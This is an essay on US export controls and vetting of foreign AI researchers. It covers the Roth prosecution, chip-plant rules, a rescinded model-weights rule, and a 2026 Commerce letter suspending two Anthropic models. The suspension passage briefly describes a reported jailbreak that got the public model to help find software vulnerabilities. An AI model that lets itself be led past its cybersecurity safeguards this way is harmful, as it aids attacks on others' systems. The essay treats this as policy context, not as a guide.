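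The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. The Indian engineer is therefore exempt once she gets a green card, although her knowledge and family ties have not changed. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat an Iranian-born Canadian as Canadian. The State Department, which controls weapons and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), considers every citizenship the person has held.

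Much of what AI researchers know falls outside both sets of rules. Published information is exempt, and so is basic research that a university is free to publish. Other technology is controlled only if it is needed to make or use an item on the government's lists, and a recipe for training a language model generally isn't. A Chinese citizen at a US lab can therefore usually learn the whole recipe without a licence. If that person later uses it at a company in Shanghai, the lab may have a trade secret claim, but there is often no export violation.

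Companies that handle controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out which staff may access the technology and under what safeguards. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A chip company's plan might let a foreign engineer do almost all of a job but keep them out of one laboratory and one set of folders until a licence arrives.

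AI companies would have to change this template. A chip company can log who opened a controlled file, but a language model can produce controlled information that nobody stored. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a nerve agent might get an answer that legally counts as weapons data. Just Security therefore proposes logging what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. The logs would also help companies catch thieves, but they would add to the surveillance that already makes staff wary of raising concerns.

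### Reece Roth and his graduate students

The best-known prosecution for sharing controlled data inside the United States was of J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth studied plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a wing. A local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, won Air Force contracts to develop them for military drones and brought Roth in to do part of the research.

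Roth assigned the work to two graduate students, an American and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. According to the appeals court's 2011 opinion, the team first tried to split the job, with the American handling the controlled data at the company and Dai doing less sensitive work at the university. The arrangement broke down as the two students pooled their results. Roth later gave an Iranian student access as well. The university's export control officer warned him that the project fell under the weapons rules, but he still took project files on a lecture trip to China in 2006.

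In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles or data without a licence. He received a four-year sentence. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data was on the government's weapons list. The court held that it was enough for him to know his actions were illegal, which made the officer's warning important evidence.

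Prosecutors did not charge Roth with spying, and he had an ordinary academic reason for involving the students. His sentence was still four times as long as Linwei Ding's, probably because the data had military uses, as did the data in Chenguang Gong's case. Roth's case also suggests that compartments are hard to maintain within one project. The two students had good reason to compare notes, and the rule that kept one of them from half the project lasted only until it became inconvenient.

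Restricting where the students could work after graduation would not have prevented the violation, which was complete once Roth gave them access. A licence application might have prevented it, because the university and the government would have had to decide beforehand whether Dai could work on the project. The State Department would probably have refused, since it has a policy of denying weapons data to Chinese nationals.

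### American engineers in Chinese chip plants, and a rule on weights

In October 2022 BIS went beyond deemed-export rules, which control what foreigners may learn, and restricted how US persons may use their own knowledge. US persons are citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and anyone inside the United States. They needed a licence to help a plant in China make advanced chips, even if they used no American technology or equipment. For the most common kind of processor, the rule covered chips made with 14- or 16-nanometre processes or better.

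American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some had to choose between their job and their US citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had given up his US citizenship by 2025.

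This rule is the nearest the United States has come to a government-run non-compete clause. It works where a private clause would not, because a person in Shanghai can ignore a Californian employer more easily than a criminal law that follows their citizenship. In the simple account of a move, the rule lowers M, the harm from what people remember. It does not cover people who are not American, and Yin's choice suggests how it can stop applying to those who are. It also covers only chip plants, so an American who trains language models does not need a licence under it to join a Chinese AI company.

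In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

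When the Commerce Department wanted to control a particular model in 2026, it had no working rule on models to apply, so it wrote a letter to one company, Anthropic.

### 12 to 30 June 2026

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", explicitly including deemed exports (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

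Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. These employees lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped train.

The letter gave no specific reason, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the order came after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and, in the administration's view, Anthropic failed to take them seriously.

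Anthropic said the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any trick. Government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model.

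Anthropic was not a neutral judge of this, since it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. Outsiders also could not inspect the evidence it described. But the claim about other models could be tested, and four members of the House of Representatives soon asked the department to test it.

Anthropic's staff held virtual meetings with officials over the next few days, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

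On Friday 26 June a second letter relaxed part of the order. Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, and neither did the organisations on an approved list or their foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

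| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person; Anthropic disables it | Licence needed for every foreign person; Anthropic disables it |
| 26 June | No licence for Anthropic's foreign staff, or for listed organisations and theirs | No change |
| 30 June | No licence for anyone | No licence for anyone |

For four days, a French engineer at Anthropic therefore needed a licence to use the public version of the model, which had cybersecurity restrictions, but could lawfully use the version without them.

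On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 returned with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a time, sent some ordinary coding work to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and staff and resources for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances led officials to relent. The new filters could mean that the original concern had some substance, or only that Anthropic was willing to make concessions to reach a settlement.

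The stated concerns were about customers tricking a public model into helping with hacking, not about insiders. Employees who already work with less guarded models don't need to trick the public one. The order probably covered foreign staff because export law restricts foreign persons, so an order under it applies to them unless there is a written exception. An exception was written two weeks later.

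The order did little to protect against theft either. Anthropic's controls on copying weights applied before, during and after those two weeks. The foreign researchers kept everything they remembered about how the company trains its models, so M did not change. B probably fell, because the order also covered foreign safety testers. The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards, would have needed a licence to continue.

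### The legal basis and the missing review

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for exports that no general rule covers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

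Lawyers at the firm considered the order novel in several ways:

- **The item.** BIS had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify what that was.
- **The export.** A customer who types questions into a model over the internet receives neither weights nor code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the position that remote access of this kind is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.
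- **The reach.** The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries. The letter applied to every foreign person in the world, including Canadians and Britons.

The lawyers did think that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

The order's reach over staff depended on the first two points. If using a model through an interface is not an export, a foreign employee who does so in San Francisco is not receiving a deemed export, unless an answer contains controlled information. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order for exceeding the government's authority. The order's withdrawal on 30 June may have left the court with little to decide. If so, the question remains open for any future letter.

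On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to stop. They also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control.

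Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review of the order and that none was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and pointed to CAISI, its testing centre.

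Kessler's answer is reasonable for the regulation on military intelligence, which BIS does enforce by letter. It is less convincing for the 2018 act, because the act describes the review that the four members were asking about. A review might also have caught the problem with staff. The Energy Department has employed foreign scientists at its laboratories for decades, and someone there would probably have asked what the order meant for the people who had built the models.

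At the same hearing Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not share them with the government first. An executive order of 2 June had made that sharing voluntary. According to Just Security, some officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, and dropped the idea from the executive order after companies objected. The letter to Anthropic briefly had the same effect there. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a wider crackdown on foreign talent.

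Foreign researchers have to take this into account when choosing an employer. They could plan around a rule with a list of models and a licensing process, though it would be a nuisance. A private letter that arrives on a Friday evening can take away their main work tool within hours, and those with other offers may prefer a country where that doesn't happen.

### The offer of help with vetting

A week before the letter, the government had suggested a gentler approach. In the memorandum that ordered the reserve of outside experts, the White House also told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to partner with willing companies, through the agency's AI Security Center, to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The forms of help mentioned in the memorandum include "assisting with personnel vetting",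 sharing intelligence on threats, joint exercises in which teams attack a company's systems, and better protection for data centres.

The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships. Under the memorandum, these "may include" vetting, so the agencies could meet the deadline without vetting any employees. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in its summary that the scheme is voluntary for companies.

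No agency or company seems to have announced a vetting arrangement by early December. One may still exist, because both sides have reasons to keep it quiet and the administration has been secretive about its related plans. Ten days after the deadline, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published its framework for sharing frontier models, leaving it unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments. But an unannounced programme would not reassure a researcher deciding whether to take a job at a US lab.

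### Vetting by access and conduct

Just Security's proposal fills in what such help could look like. It starts from what a person's job lets them reach:

1. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
2. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or hacking, would go through a review of their contacts abroad.
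3. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines.

The second step borrows from an ITAR provision that lets certain organisations share defence data with employees of other nationalities if they check for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, continuing dealings with those countries' agents or business ties. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. The provision was written mainly for foreign companies that receive American defence data, so applying it to US labs would go beyond its main purpose, but the labs could easily use the same test.

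To illustrate how much work this saves, suppose a lab has 1,500 foreign employees, of whom 1,350 need the basic check (1 hour each), 120 the review of contacts (20 hours each) and 30 the full investigation (200 hours each).

1,350 × 1 + 120 × 20 + 30 × 200 = 9,750 hours

That is about five people working full-time for a year. Investigating all 1,500 as closely as the top 30 would take 300,000 hours, or nearly 160 people for a year.

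The weakness of the scheme is that it covers foreign staff because export law does. Gong, a US citizen, would have been outside it.

Even good vetting would not remove the need for licences. Some exceptions let citizens of partner countries see controlled technology without a licence, but none covers Chinese citizens. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. For weapons data, there is little point in applying because of the policy of denial. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals off some tests of whether a model can help build weapons. Few jobs are involved, but they are safety jobs, so part of the burden would fall on B.

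### California's rules on background reports

Most frontier labs are in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that employers buy from outside firms. An employer must tell the candidate in writing what kind of inquiry it plans, get written permission, and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report.

These protections are sensible for an ordinary job applicant, who may need to correct a mistake about a criminal record, but awkward for an inquiry into foreign influence. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A planted agent who could read the report would learn what the investigators knew and what they had missed.

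Just Security suggests two ways around this. Government investigators could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of jobs. Either would leave an honest researcher worse off, because they couldn't correct errors in evidence they hadn't seen. For example, a flag for contact with a Chinese official might refer to a cousin, or to a different person with the same name. A fair version would at least tell the researcher the general concern and let someone outside the company hear the reply.

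Federal law also bars employers from using export rules as an excuse to turn away people who are not foreign persons under those rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export checks. A lab that responded to the June letter by hiring only citizens could face a similar case.

### How much US labs depend on foreign researchers

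No AI company publishes the nationalities of its staff, so the usual figures come from studies of leading researchers. In July 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security.

The think tank MacroPolo used a different measure in its Global AI Talent Tracker, sorting researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, by where they earned their first degree. Among those at US institutions in 2022, 38 percent had earned it in China and 37 percent in the United States, up from 27 and 31 percent in 2019. Just Security gives the 38 percent as a share of everyone publishing at leading conferences in 2024, apparently by mistake.

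Neither figure measures how many people an export order would affect. Someone who grew up in Wuhan and became a US citizen in 2015 counts as foreign-born, and as Chinese-educated in MacroPolo's data, but not as a foreign person in export law. The share who would lose access under an order like the June letter must therefore be below 70 percent, perhaps far below. It would be largest among recent graduates, who do much of the research and have not had time to get green cards.

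### The case for keeping some people out

Supporters of exclusion can accept all of this and still argue, as the eleven senators did about the national laboratories, that no vetting can rule out future coercion. That argument is even stronger for people with access to model weights. A bright-line rule is also easy to apply because it requires no intelligence files or judgments about which family ties matter, and the State Department has used such a rule for weapons data for years.

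How strong this is depends on how much more likely a Chinese citizen is to steal than anyone else with the same access. Suppose 40 people can reach a lab's weights, ten of them Chinese citizens. Each of the other 30 has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and each of the ten is r times as likely to do so. The expected number of thefts in a year is

30 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.001 × r = 0.03 + 0.01r

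If r is 2, this comes to 0.05 thefts a year, or one in 20 years. Replacing the ten with other people would lower it to 0.04. Better controls on copying that halved everyone's chance of theft would lower it to 0.025, and everyone could keep their job. Replacing the ten lowers the risk more than the better controls only if r is above 5. If r were 20, the ten would account for 0.2 of the 0.23 expected thefts a year, and the case for replacing them would be very strong.

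Nobody has published a good estimate of r. The known cases are too few, and prosecutors may look harder at some nationalities than at others. A lab can also combine exclusion with the controls, but exclusion adds less as the controls improve. With the controls in place and r at 2, replacing the ten would prevent only another 0.005 thefts a year.

This calculation covers people who can access the weights. Excluding Chinese citizens from the whole company is harder to justify, because those who leave will remember its methods and some may go to China, as Qian Xuesen did. China recruits AI researchers through talent programmes such as Qiming, and Just Security says it has also approached leading researchers with no ties to the country. Limiting the exclusion to a few dozen custodians would give those recruiters far fewer departing researchers to approach. The lab might still lose those custodians,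 whose angry departure would be among the most damaging to it.

### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government also worries about AI secrets leaking to the United States. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the country. Officials feared that they might give away confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. People who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met. The following month The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports.

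RAND's fourth security level for methods would also require companies to approve travel by staff with sensitive knowledge, so American labs may end up with a milder version of the same policy. Travel approval protects against someone coaxing secrets out of a researcher at a conference dinner, and against a researcher leaving for a holiday and taking a job abroad. But an American employer could not lawfully keep an employee's passport, and an employee who dislikes the rule can resign.

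China's travel restrictions on AI researchers probably do more harm than they appear to. Researchers who cannot travel miss conversations about other people's failed experiments and safety tests. A Chinese student finishing a doctorate in California also has to consider that they may find it hard to leave China again after going home to work on AI. In late 2025, before the letter to Anthropic, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 were still at one.
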